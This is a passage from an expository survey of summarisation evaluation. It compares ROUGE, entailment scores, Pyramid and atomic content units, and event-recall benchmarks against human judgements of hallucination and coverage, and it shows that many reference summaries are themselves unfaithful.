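Three trained annotators read each article alongside the reference summary and each of the four systems' summaries. They were told to judge only hallucination, not general quality. They marked every unsupported stretch of words and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. Agreement on individual words was substantial, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

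In a second round, three annotators used Wikipedia and Google as well as the article to judge whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. The researchers assumed, without checking, that the references were true. In the table below, all columns except ROUGE-1 show percentages of the 500 summaries.

| | ROUGE-1 | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
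| PtGen | 30.0 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| References | – | 7.4 | 73.1 | 23.1 | – |

For every system, roughly three quarters of the summaries contained a hallucination, usually an extrinsic one. Few of the hallucinated summaries were factual, about one in nine for BertS2S and one in 29 for PtGen. These counts are cautious because all three annotators had to agree that a summary was factual.

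ROUGE-1 and faithfulness rank the three systems without pretraining in opposite orders. TranS2S has the highest ROUGE-1 and the lowest share of faithful summaries, while PtGen has the lowest ROUGE-1 and the highest faithful share. These rankings are weak evidence of a real reversal. The differences in ROUGE between the three were not statistically significant, and the gap of four percentage points in faithfulness is only 20 summaries out of 500. Two random rankings of three systems would also be exact opposites one time in six. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE did not distinguish the three systems and was not a useful guide to which was the most faithful.

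BertS2S led on both measures. Its lead in ROUGE-1 was about six points, far more than the typical half-point margin for the best system in a paper. Maynez and colleagues attribute its advantage to pretraining, which they think made it better at interpreting the articles and gave it more background knowledge. When one system is better in most respects, overlap and faithfulness can agree even though the overlap score doesn't check the summary against the article.

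The bottom row of the table shows that only 23.1% of the references were faithful, mainly because journalists put facts in the opening sentence that they don't repeat later. A system that reproduced every reference word for word would get a perfect ROUGE score but have a smaller share of faithful summaries than BertS2S or PtGen. The first premise of overlap scoring, that the reference contains only supported content, is therefore false for most articles in this dataset.

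A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much of a summary is invented. PtGen had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BertS2S, but its hallucinations were longer. Across all annotations, annotators marked about 12,100 of PtGen's words as extrinsic, compared with 9,300 for BertS2S.

### Correlation with faithfulness

Maynez and colleagues also measured how strongly automatic scores correlated with the annotators' labels across individual summaries. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, and reported its absolute value.

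| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

The entailment score is a model's estimate of the probability that the article implies the summary. Its correlation with faithfulness was more than twice that of ROUGE-1, even though the model was trained on pairs of sentences, not whole articles. The question-answering score also uses the article, testing whether it gives the same answers as the summary, but this score did worse than ROUGE. Its questions came from the summaries, and a question about a hallucinated summary could sometimes be answered correctly from the article.

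The researchers then used entailment to choose one of the four systems' summaries for each article. Compared with always using BertS2S, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% and lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. A developer who relied on ROUGE would have rejected the change, since a loss of 2.5 points is about five times the usual winning margin.

Some loss of ROUGE was almost inevitable because the other three systems had much lower scores, but the loss was partly avoidable. When the researchers trained the entailment model further on their own annotations, 31.7% of its choices were faithful, with a ROUGE-1 of 37.3. Faithfulness and overlap therefore do not always conflict, but optimising one does not optimise the other.

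Entailment is not a complete measure of quality either. The first sentence of any article follows from the article, so a system could get an excellent entailment score by copying that sentence every time. Maynez and colleagues concluded that evaluations need to combine entailment scores with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE.

### How reliable the human labels are

These comparisons all treat the annotators' labels as correct, but the labels depend heavily on the rule for combining the annotators' marks. A word counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked it. Under that rule, 1,531 of the 2,000 system summaries contained hallucinations. Yet the researchers sent 1,869 summaries with marked hallucinations to the second round, presumably including those that only one or two annotators had marked. If so, counting words that even one annotator marked would have reduced the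 share of faithful summaries from 23% to about 7%.

A different problem arises when annotators give one verdict on a summary of several sentences. Strictly, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators instead accept a summary when most of it is supported. If two of three sentences are faithful, the strict rule scores the summary 0, the minimum of its sentence scores, while the average is 0.67. An annotator going by general impression may call that summary faithful.

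To test this, they had five language models judge every sentence in four existing collections of labelled texts. They then correlated the minimum and the average of each text's sentence judgements with its original label. The average fitted the labels better than the minimum with all five models in two collections, and with three of the five in the other two.

The two uniform results are less informative about human readers than they look. One comes from HaluEval, which labelled the original references faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful versions, without anyone judging the summaries. The other comes from a collection made up mostly of answers and claims rather than summaries. An annotator who reviewed a sample of its sentences found that 54% were fragments or too unclear to judge.

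The CNN/DailyMail summaries are closer to the usual setting for ROUGE, and for them the two correlations never differed by more than about 0.02. The comparison also requires fairly accurate model judges, because one false alarm changes the minimum to 0 but barely moves the average. For these news summaries, the test is valid only if the judges are wrong about fewer than 17.5% of sentences. Their estimated error rates were between 12% and 16%, but only 25 summaries were checked, so the margins of error extended to at least 22%.

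A small difference does not prove the labels are sound, though. In a simulation based on the same collection, the average was ahead by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

Rereading the summaries gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked for texts labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the faithful-labelled summaries in CNN/DailyMail and 7% to 40% in the other collections. An annotator then checked a sample of the flagged sentences and found that 50% to 89% were unfaithful, depending on the collection. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said the club's manager was six games away from the title. The count excludes errors that even one of the five models missed, so the true number could be higher.

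The main analysis excludes one-sentence summaries like those in XSum, but annotators can also overlook errors within a sentence. Zhang and colleagues split sentences from two more datasets into about five claims each and again compared the minimum with the average. The average fitted the human labels better in all ten comparisons. They also reviewed 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful but all five models had flagged, and confirmed an error in nine. One of these described a resolution as passing with "unanimous support", although the source recorded only that the ayes had it.

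The annotators of the BBC summaries had to mark particular words, which probably made them less likely to judge by general impression. The errors they missed, together with the requirement for unanimity, would make the published shares of faithful summaries too high. Label errors are much less likely to explain the weak result for ROUGE. Random errors lower the correlation of every score, and entailment still reached a correlation of 0.431 on the same labels. If annotators do forgive a single error in an otherwise accurate summary, that could even raise ROUGE's correlation with their labels, because one wrong word also lowers a ROUGE score very little.

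### ROUGE as a label for hallucinated answers

Some researchers have used ROUGE more directly, to label texts as hallucinated. This is common in question answering, where a model answers from memory and developers test programs that try to detect its false answers. To find out which answers are false, developers often take a shortcut and label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L against a reference answer is below 0.3. "Hallucination" here means a false answer, so the label concerns factuality, not faithfulness to a source article.

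In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared this shortcut with human judgement on 200 answers by Mistral 7B, a small language model. Three annotators judged each answer, and refusals counted as incorrect. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and Mistral's answer.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
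|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

Precision is the share of answers labelled as hallucinations that people also judged incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect answers that the method found. The figures fit a sample with 70 incorrect answers. Each method found 67 of them, but the ROUGE rule also labelled 100 correct answers as hallucinations, compared with 24 for the model judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

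Length causes most of the errors. The reference answer for when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813". A model answered in a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication. Only one word matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L is 0.15, and the answer is labelled a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, any correct answer of six or more words falls below the cut-off. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has, a model answered "23 episodes" where the reference has "24 episodes". Half the words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.50 and the wrong answer passes.

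ROUGE labels can make a detector look much better than it is. One simple detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's words are under the model that generated it. Janiak and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that they rank a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. On Mistral's answers to a set of Google search questions, perplexity scored 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from the model judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

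On the same answers, a detector that measured only length scored 0.934 with the ROUGE labels, higher than every published method in the comparison, but 0.634 with the judge's labels. The detectors that seemed to work best were partly detecting long answers.

ROUGE and the model judge differ less when the answers resemble the references in form. On the search questions, ROUGE rated 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the model judge rated 39.0% correct. After the researchers put five short example answers in the prompt, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. With the examples, the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, were 28.1% and 29.2%, so the two methods almost agreed on its accuracy once its answers had the expected format.

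## Content recovery and the coverage of salient events

A summary can report true facts and still leave out the main event. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, had language models summarise sets of three political news articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. One set concerned President Trump's attempt to reinstate his travel ban, which a court in San Francisco had refused. A version of Llama 2 wrote that a judge in Seattle had blocked the ban, but it left out the San Francisco court's refusal.

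Lei and Huang count the Seattle judge as a hallucination because the court named in the articles is in San Francisco. A Seattle judge did block the ban in February 2017, before the San Francisco court refused to restore it, so the detail was factual. But the summary omitted the main event. When the researchers added a graph of the events in the articles and the relations between them, the model's summary included the refusal, and the BLEU score rose from 7.35 to 15.59 out of 100.

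### Four meanings of coverage

Papers use words such as "coverage", "recall" and "relevance" for four different measurements:

- recall of the reference's words, which is ROUGE recall
- recall of the reference's facts, in any wording
- recall of the source article's important content, whether or not the reference includes it
- a general rating of relevance, which is one mark for how well a summary selects its content

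The library article from the first section shows how much the first three can differ. Its four main facts are the closure, the June date, the $2 million roof repair and the move of the books to the high school. The editor's reference, "The council will close the library in June", includes only the first two.

| System summary | Reference's words | Reference's facts | Article's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
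| The council will not close the library in June. | 8/8 | 0/2 | 0/4 |
| Councillors voted to shut Elm Street library from June. | 2/8 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Elm Street library will shut to avoid a $2 million roof repair, and the high school will take its books. | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A different summary scores highest in each column. The false summary has perfect word recall, the second conveys everything in the reference, and the third gives the reader the most information about the article.

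A relevance rating is harder to interpret because it usually covers both whether the summary includes what is important and whether it leaves out what is not. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, had GPT-4o rate completeness and relevance separately, from 1 to 5. One kind of training raised the completeness of a small model's summaries from 3.30 to 3.51 and lowered their relevance from 4.23 to 4.05. These changes are small, but a single rating of "content" could have hidden both.

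Some metrics use the reference's facts as a stand-in for the article's important content. Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2020) make this assumption explicit in *Fact-based Content Weighting for Evaluating Abstractive Summarisation*. Their metric weights each fact in the article by its similarity to the facts in the human reference, weights it again by its similarity to the facts in the system's summary, and correlates the two sets of weights. A fact's importance therefore depends on the reference, and the roof repair would get little weight because the editor left it out.

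### Letting several writers decide what matters

The last column of the table assumes that all four facts are equally important, which another reader might dispute. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, in *The Pyramid Method*, start from the observation that people choose different content when they summarise, and that summaries with different content can be equally good. The method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses this variation to decide how important each fact is:

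1. Several people each write a reference summary of the same text.
2. Annotators divide the references into content units, usually shorter than a sentence, and group the units that express the same content.
3. Each unit receives a weight equal to the number of writers who included it.
4. Annotators look for these units in a system's summary and add up their weights.
5. They divide the total by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach.

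Suppose four editors summarise the library article. All four mention the closure, three mention June, three mention the roof repair and two mention the books, so the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2. A summary with the closure and June totals 7, the most that two units can reach, and scores 1.00. A summary with the closure and the roof repair also scores 1.00, although its content is different. One with the closure and the books scores 6/7, or 0.86.

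A low Pyramid score does not prove that a summary contains a hallucination. If the first of these summaries also claims that a museum will close, it has three units, one of which has no weight because no editor mentioned it. The best possible total for three units is 10, so the score falls to 0.70. It would fall by the same amount if the extra unit were the true detail that the council voted on a Tuesday, which no editor mentioned either.

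A later version of the score always divides by the highest possible total for a summary of average human length, which is three units here. The summary with the closure and June then scores 0.70, whether or not it includes the museum. This version measures recall, so an invented addition does not lower the score.

The method needs several references for each text, and its units have no precise definition. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises the lack of a definition because annotators draw the boundaries differently, so some units hold more content than others and the results are hard to reproduce. The boundaries affect the score. If one annotator treats the roof repair as a single unit and another separates the damage from the price, a summary that omits the repair loses one unit with the first annotator's division and two with the second's.

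### Atomic content units

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* adapts the idea to datasets with one reference per article. It divides the reference into atomic content units, which are facts that annotators don't need to split further. The researchers concede that a practical definition of these units may be impossible, and they wrote all the units themselves, following shared rules. For each reference sentence, they wrote one unit for the main information and one for each additional fact, repeating only the context it needed. The library reference would give "The council will close the library" and "The library will close in June".

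Crowd workers who had passed a test then read the systems' summaries and marked which units each contained. A summary's score is the share of units it contains. The units are unweighted because one reference can't show which facts most writers would include.

Long summaries have an advantage under this rule, so the paper also defines a normalised score. For a summary longer than its reference, it is

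> normalised score = share of units present × e^((1 − L) ÷ α)

where L is the summary's length divided by the reference's length, and α controls the strength of the penalty. With α = 2, a summary one and a half times as long as the reference keeps 78% of its score. Shorter summaries incur no penalty. The researchers set α so as to remove the correlation between score and length.

They used the method to score about 22,000 summaries from 28 systems on three datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SamSum, a collection of chat conversations. Agreement between the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.76, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 for crowd workers in two earlier collections.

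That agreement concerns the second step, in which workers look for units someone else has written, so it doesn't show that two people would write the same units. The researchers reply that they use the same list for every system, so its quirks should not favour any of them. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a system that regularly omits the kind of fact the writers split into many units would still be penalised too heavily.

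The twelve systems tested on CNN/DailyMail conveyed between 36% and 45% of the reference's units. GSum conveyed 44.5% and GLOBAL 36.4%, although their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were almost equal despite their summaries' different lengths. After normalising for length, their scores were much closer, at 34.9 and 34.1.

Such differences are hard to detect in small studies. With 50 to 100 articles, the typical size of a human evaluation, the chance of detecting a real difference reached 80% only when the systems' ROUGE-1 recall differed by more than five points. For differences of one to two points, the chance was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500.

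### Asking readers about the source article

Pyramid scores and atomic content units depend on references, so a system gets no credit under either for important content that every reference writer left out. The alternative is to ask someone who has read the source article whether the summary covers its important content.

Lei and Huang asked one question about content recovery and another about hallucination, both judged against the three input articles. Their coverage scores are consistent with yes-or-no answers on 38 or 39 summaries per system. GPT-4 ranked first on coverage, but not on ROUGE or BLEU. Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, but the answers don't show whether a summary misses one important point or most of them. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) uses a five-grade scale, from covering none of the article's main arguments, through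 about half, to all of them.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* found a problem with rating summaries against the article, although this seems to be the most direct measure of content recovery. The paper compared four ways of judging summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Some workers rated how well a summary covered the important information in the article, others rated its similarity to the reference, and others rated how much they liked it without seeing the article. The fourth method was the normalised count of content units.

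Across the twelve systems, coverage ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who had not seen the article and at 0.88 with summary length. They correlated at −0.25 with similarity to the reference and at −0.09 with the unit count. The workers who rated coverage agreed poorly with each other, with an alpha of 0.22.

These figures have two possible explanations. Longer summaries may cover more of the article, and readers may like them for that reason even without seeing the article. Or the workers may have rated general appeal instead of coverage. A small follow-up supports the second explanation. Among four workers who had each rated about 20 articles, a worker's coverage ratings correlated at 0.40 with the ratings the same worker gave without seeing the article, but at only 0.19 with other workers' coverage ratings.

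Ratings against the article and unit counts are both imperfect checks on ROUGE. The ratings compare the summary with the right text but may not measure content recovery. Unit counts are more reliable, but they measure how much of the reference the summary recovers.

### Scoring events one by one

News summaries exist largely to report events, and several benchmarks now count those events directly. *EventSum* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) covers 5,100 events from a Chinese online encyclopedia, with an average of 11 news articles about each. For the test set, annotators marked the smaller events within each article, along with the times, places, people and organisations involved. They also summarised each article, then merged the summaries into one reference and the marked events into one list. They then noted which events caused others, and a language model added the chronological order.

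The benchmark has four recall scores. One of the entries, on floods in the Chinese province of Hebei in 2023, illustrates them:

- Event recall counts statements such as "29 people had died by 10 August".
- Argument recall counts details such as the date and the province.
- Causal recall counts links such as the typhoon that brought the heavy rain.
- Temporal recall counts sequences, such as flooding followed by reconstruction.

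Each score is the share of the listed items that follow from the summary, according to a trained entailment model. The list comes from the people who wrote the reference, so these scores still depend on what the annotators selected. An item can match in any wording, however, unlike in ROUGE. The researchers tested ten language models without training them on the dataset. These are the results for five of them:

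| Model | ROUGE-1 | Event recall | Argument recall | Causal recall | Temporal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glm-4-9b-chat-1M | 49.3 | 23.9 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 31.8 |
| glm-4-9b-chat | 48.2 | 16.2 | 32.8 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 21.7 | 46.2 | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-7b-Instruct | 47.2 | 27.4 | 48.4 | 66.7 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.1 | 25.7 | 50.3 | 67.3 | 56.8 |

The two glm models differ by about one point in ROUGE-1, but one conveyed twice as many of the causal and temporal links as the other. Claude 3 Opus ranked only sixth of the ten models on ROUGE-1 but led on three of the four recall scores.

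Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 to −1. Across all ten models, tau between ROUGE-1 and event recall is 0.33, compared with 0.29 for argument recall and about 0 for causal and temporal recall. Ranking the models by ROUGE-1 therefore gave a weak indication of which ones reported the events and none of which ones explained how the events were connected.

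To check the entailment models, Zhu and colleagues scored 50 of Claude's summaries by hand. The human and model judgements agreed on more than 90% of the items of each kind, but event recall was 19.2% by the entailment model and 24.2% by the human scores. That is a gap of five points, and the top six models on event recall are less than six points apart. They argue that the underestimate doesn't affect comparisons, but this is true only if it is about the same for every model, and they checked only Claude. The event test also seems very strict. A summary can hardly convey that one event caused another without mentioning both, yet causal recall is far higher than event recall, even in the human scores. Summaries probably often mention an event but omit a detail in the listed sentence.

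### How the choice of events changes the ranking

A program can also find the events itself. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 Norwegian news articles, each with three human-written summaries. The program looks for 34 types of event, such as an arrest or an election, and for the participants and their roles. For example, it might find an arrest and identify "over 450 people" as those arrested.

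The event-overlap score averages the matches in event type, role and participant. It measures recall when the summary is compared with the references, as the share of the references' events that the summary contains. The comparison with the article instead measures precision, the share of the summary's events that the article contains, which is closer to a check for hallucination than to a measure of coverage. The researchers calculated the precision score twice, once with events that the program found in the articles and once with events that people had marked there.

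| Summaries by | ROUGE-L | Overlap with references | Events in the summaries | Overlap with article, events found by program | Overlap with article, events marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 41.1 | 34.6 | 49 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Normistral-7b-warm-instruct | 37.8 | 62.8 | 92 | 84.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (AI Sweden) | 36.7 | 48.3 | 62 | 89.6 | 75.8 |
| Normistral-11b-warm | 34.9 | 64.9 | 90 | 89.9 | 75.5 |
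| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Meta) | 28.8 | 37.1 | 46 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct (AI Sweden) | 24.5 | 32.3 | 45 | 83.7 | 75.6 |
| People | – | – | 71 to 77 | 81.2 | 67.6 |

Normistral-11b-warm ranks first when the program finds the events in the article, but fifth when people mark them. Four of the six models score within 1.2 points of each other on the events people marked, so their order means little, but the best model still depends on which method is used. The human summaries score lowest with both methods, so it is doubtful that a higher score means a better summary.

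The disagreement is clearer in the comparison with the references, where Mistral-Nemo is first on ROUGE-L and fifth on events. Part of the reason is that the two Normistral models report almost twice as many events, which raises their recall. But replacing recall with F1, which also accounts for precision, leaves the order of all six models unchanged, although the gap between first and fifth place shrinks from 30 points to 17.

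You et al. conclude that language models often focus on different events from human writers. Their evidence is incomplete because they don't compare the three human summaries of each article with each other. The models may differ from people no more than people differ among themselves.

### A benchmark for specific questions

Whether an event is important also depends on what the reader wants to know. In *Query-Focused Event Summarization*, Hu and Wang (2026) built a benchmark around 104 queries, such as an oil spill's effect on wildlife, covering eight large news subjects. Annotators made each reference by selecting the relevant events from an existing timeline of the subject. Systems wrote their summaries from hundreds of news documents.

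Besides ROUGE and BLEU, the benchmark has an event-level score. It treats each sentence of a summary as one event and uses a language model to check whether that event matches one in the reference. Each reference event can be matched only once. For a query about charges against the Libyan leader Gadhafi, the reference lists five events. The summary from the researchers' own system, SHC, contained 13 events, three of which matched, so its precision was 3/13 and its recall 3/5. The summary from a rival system, FG-RAG, contained 26 events, four of which matched, so its precision was 4/26 and its recall 4/5. SHC has the higher F1, 0.33 to 0.26, although FG-RAG recovered more of the reference.

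The averages over all queries, with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge of events, were as follows. All the systems worked from the same relevant documents.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU | Event F1 | Events per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHC | 38.7 | 10.4 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 28.0 |
| Topic_TLS | 30.0 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 40.5 |
| GraphRAG | 27.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 16.3 |
| UnstructBase | 27.5 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 17.7 |
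| FG-RAG | 27.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 10.7 | 47.0 |

SHC scores highest on every measure, but the other four systems rank differently depending on the measure. FG-RAG is last on ROUGE-1 but second on event F1 and ROUGE-2. Among these four systems, Kendall's tau with event F1 is −0.33 for ROUGE-1 and BLEU, and 0.67 for ROUGE-2. These values are rough, because with only four systems, swapping two adjacent ones changes tau by 0.33. A firmer result is that GraphRAG, UnstructBase and FG-RAG are within 0.7 points of each other on ROUGE-1 but range from 1.9 to 10.7 on event F1.

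The event score depends on which model is the judge. When Qwen3-32B replaces DeepSeek-v3, SHC's lead over FG-RAG shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.2. FG-RAG has much higher recall than SHC under both judges, at 21.6 to 15.3 with DeepSeek and 43.0 to 28.7 with Qwen.

Three postgraduate annotators then matched events by hand for the two systems on the eight queries about Yemen. In their matching, SHC had higher recall (42.0 to 32.6) and higher precision (26.9 to 12.5). Hu and Wang describe this as consistent with the automatic evaluation, but only the precision and F1 rankings agree, while the recall ranking is reversed. They report elsewhere that the model judges tend to count a broad statement as a match for a specific event, and that FG-RAG's output contains many broad statements. That would explain the reversal, but so might the small sample of queries on a single subject.

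The benchmark shows that ROUGE can be inaccurate in measuring how well a summary recovers the reference's events. Because the human scores are also based on the reference, the benchmark does not show how much of the documents' important content any system recovered.

### Why faithfulness and coverage need separate scores

A system can make its summaries more faithful by writing less, even by copying a single sentence, but the summaries then cover fewer of the important events. A sentence about the typhoon and the rain in Hebei would leave out the 29 deaths, the 110 flooded counties and the reconstruction. The loss is smaller for a single news story, whose first sentence often reports the main event.

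A longer summary covers more but is more likely to contain an error, even if its author is equally careful throughout. Suppose each statement has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary of three statements then has an 86% chance of being entirely faithful, and a summary of ten has a 60% chance.

This arithmetic applies when one error makes the whole summary unfaithful. Lakara and colleagues instead measured the share of a summary's statements that the source supports. That share would not change with length if the error rate were constant, but it fell as summaries grew longer. This suggests that the error rate rose with length, at least in the small models tested (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). Very short summaries were faithful but often contained too little information to be useful.

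Their solution was a balanced score, the average of faithfulness and completeness. GPT-4o rated completeness from 1 to 5 by comparing the summary with the reference. Judging by the published figures, the researchers then divided this rating by 5. Averaging lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low one on the other. A perfectly faithful summary with the lowest completeness rating would get (1.0 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.60, almost the same as the 0.62 that the smallest model scored before training. Reporting the two scores side by side would avoid this.

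Judges' instructions can also blur the distinction between coverage and faithfulness. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* states that its coverage scale does not necessarily address factual accuracy. But the middle grade on its faithfulness scale is for summaries with notable "inaccuracies or omissions", so a summary could lose marks for faithfulness by leaving something out.

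One system can be better than another at both faithfulness and coverage. In the *TrueBrief* experiments, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 0.5-billion one on faithfulness (0.95 against 0.72) and completeness (3.30 against 2.57). Training can also change one without the other. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to prefer accurate summaries over versions with inserted errors raised its faithfulness from 0.81 to 0.86, while its completeness stayed almost the same, at 3.20 compared with 3.22.

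## The reference summary as a standard

ROUGE, atomic content units and most of the event scores reward a system for recovering the content of a reference summary, so any error in the reference becomes part of the standard. Only 23.1% of the BBC references that Maynez and colleagues examined were faithful to their articles. Those references are an extreme case because they are the articles' opening sentences, but references that people wrote as summaries also contain unsupported content.

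### Unsupported content in references

Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, had three fluent English speakers read 100 New York Times articles, each with four summaries in random order. A person had written one of the four. The others came from BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the newspaper's summaries, and from two systems the researchers had built. One of these, ASGARD, also used a graph of the people and events in the article. The readers looked for three kinds of error:

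- hallucination
- a fact out of context, meaning one given without the context it needs or in the wrong context
- deletion or substitution, meaning a subject, object or clause wrongly dropped or swapped

An error counted if at least two of the three readers marked it. In the table, the ROUGE scores come from the full test set and the other figures from the 100 articles.

| Summaries by | ROUGE-1 | Hallucination | Out of context | Deletion or substitution |
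|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 53.3 | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| ASGARD | 51.3 | 23% | 14% | 9% |
| The same system without the graph | 49.2 | 9% | 26% | 22% |
| People | – | 21% | 10% | 10% |

About one in five human-written summaries contained a hallucination, a higher rate than for two of the three systems. The system with the lowest ROUGE score hallucinated significantly less than the others, but it made the most errors of the other two kinds.

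Huang and colleagues found that human writers tend to add their own knowledge of the world. For example, a writer summarizing an article about events in Boston may write that they happened in Massachusetts. The readers were not required to distinguish true additions from invented ones, so the 21% measures a lack of faithfulness and may include few falsehoods.

The researchers also compared ROUGE scores for summaries with and without each kind of error. Summaries with out-of-context or deletion errors tended to score lower, as they should, but summaries with hallucinations scored slightly higher. All these relationships were weak. Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation, was between −0.19 and 0.14 for every combination of ROUGE version and error type. One would expect references like these to produce a small positive relation with hallucination, because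 a system that adds "Massachusetts" gains a matching word when the reference has it too.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, checked 150 references from CNN/DailyMail with an error scheme called PolyTope. An annotator marks each faulty stretch of a summary and chooses the type of error and the part of the sentence it affects. A program then assigns 1, 5 or 10 penalty points, and the score is

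> PolyTope score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

A single 10-point error in a 50-word summary therefore lowers the score by 20 points. The references had 63 accuracy errors and no fluency errors, and scored 96.41 overall. Hallucinated content accounted for most of the lost points. One reference has "on Wednesday" where the article has "on April 1", and others include lines such as "Click here for more news".

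These references were still much better than the systems' summaries by the same standard. The 150 references had 63 accuracy errors, so at least 87 of them had none. BART, the best of the ten systems tested, had 254 errors and scored 89.37. Errors in the references are therefore much less common in CNN/DailyMail than in the BBC collection.

### Where references come from

Many references in large collections are text that already accompanied the article online, not summaries that someone wrote from the article alone. The researchers who built the collections used this text because they needed hundreds of thousands of pairs. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, call this "incidental supervision". XSum uses each article's opening sentence, and CNN/DailyMail uses the highlights published with each article.

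Highlights are written for readers who can also see the headline and photographs, so they don't have to make sense on their own. One Daily Mail article in the study is about a pink Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000. Its reference summary opens with a "rare tote", mentions Hermès only in the last of its three sentences and never gives the price.

The writer of a reference may also know more than is in the text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. In one post, a man asks for advice about a first date at the beach and calls himself "really nervous and excited" and "a bit scared". His own summary calls him "terrified". He may well have been, but a system could not have determined that from the post alone.

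Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, tested whether newer references have the same problem. For each of five tasks, they collected 50 recent texts using the methods of the standard collections, then had annotators count hallucinations in the references and in GPT-4's summaries.

| Task | Hallucinations in references | Hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 13 | 8 |
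| Several news articles at once | 62 | 5 |
| English news into Chinese | 15 | 16 |
| Dialogue | 15 | 5 |
| Computer code | 46 | 9 |

The reference summaries for sets of news articles had more than one hallucination each on average, and 73% of these were extrinsic, compared with 89% for code. The number of hallucinations depends heavily on the collection. For single news articles, the references were only slightly worse than GPT-4's summaries, but for sets of news articles and for code, a system could come closer to the reference by inventing more.

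### How people rate the references

Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate reference summaries alongside system summaries, without treating the references as the standard. They used 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and three workers rated each summary. The workers judged faithfulness as yes or no and rated relevance and coherence from 1 to 5. The systems included Pegasus and BRIO, which are fine-tuned, and GPT-3 Instruct, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

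| Summaries | Faithfulness, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | Faithfulness, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3 Instruct | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |

The references had the lowest rating in every column. Even the systems that had learned from such references did better than the references themselves.

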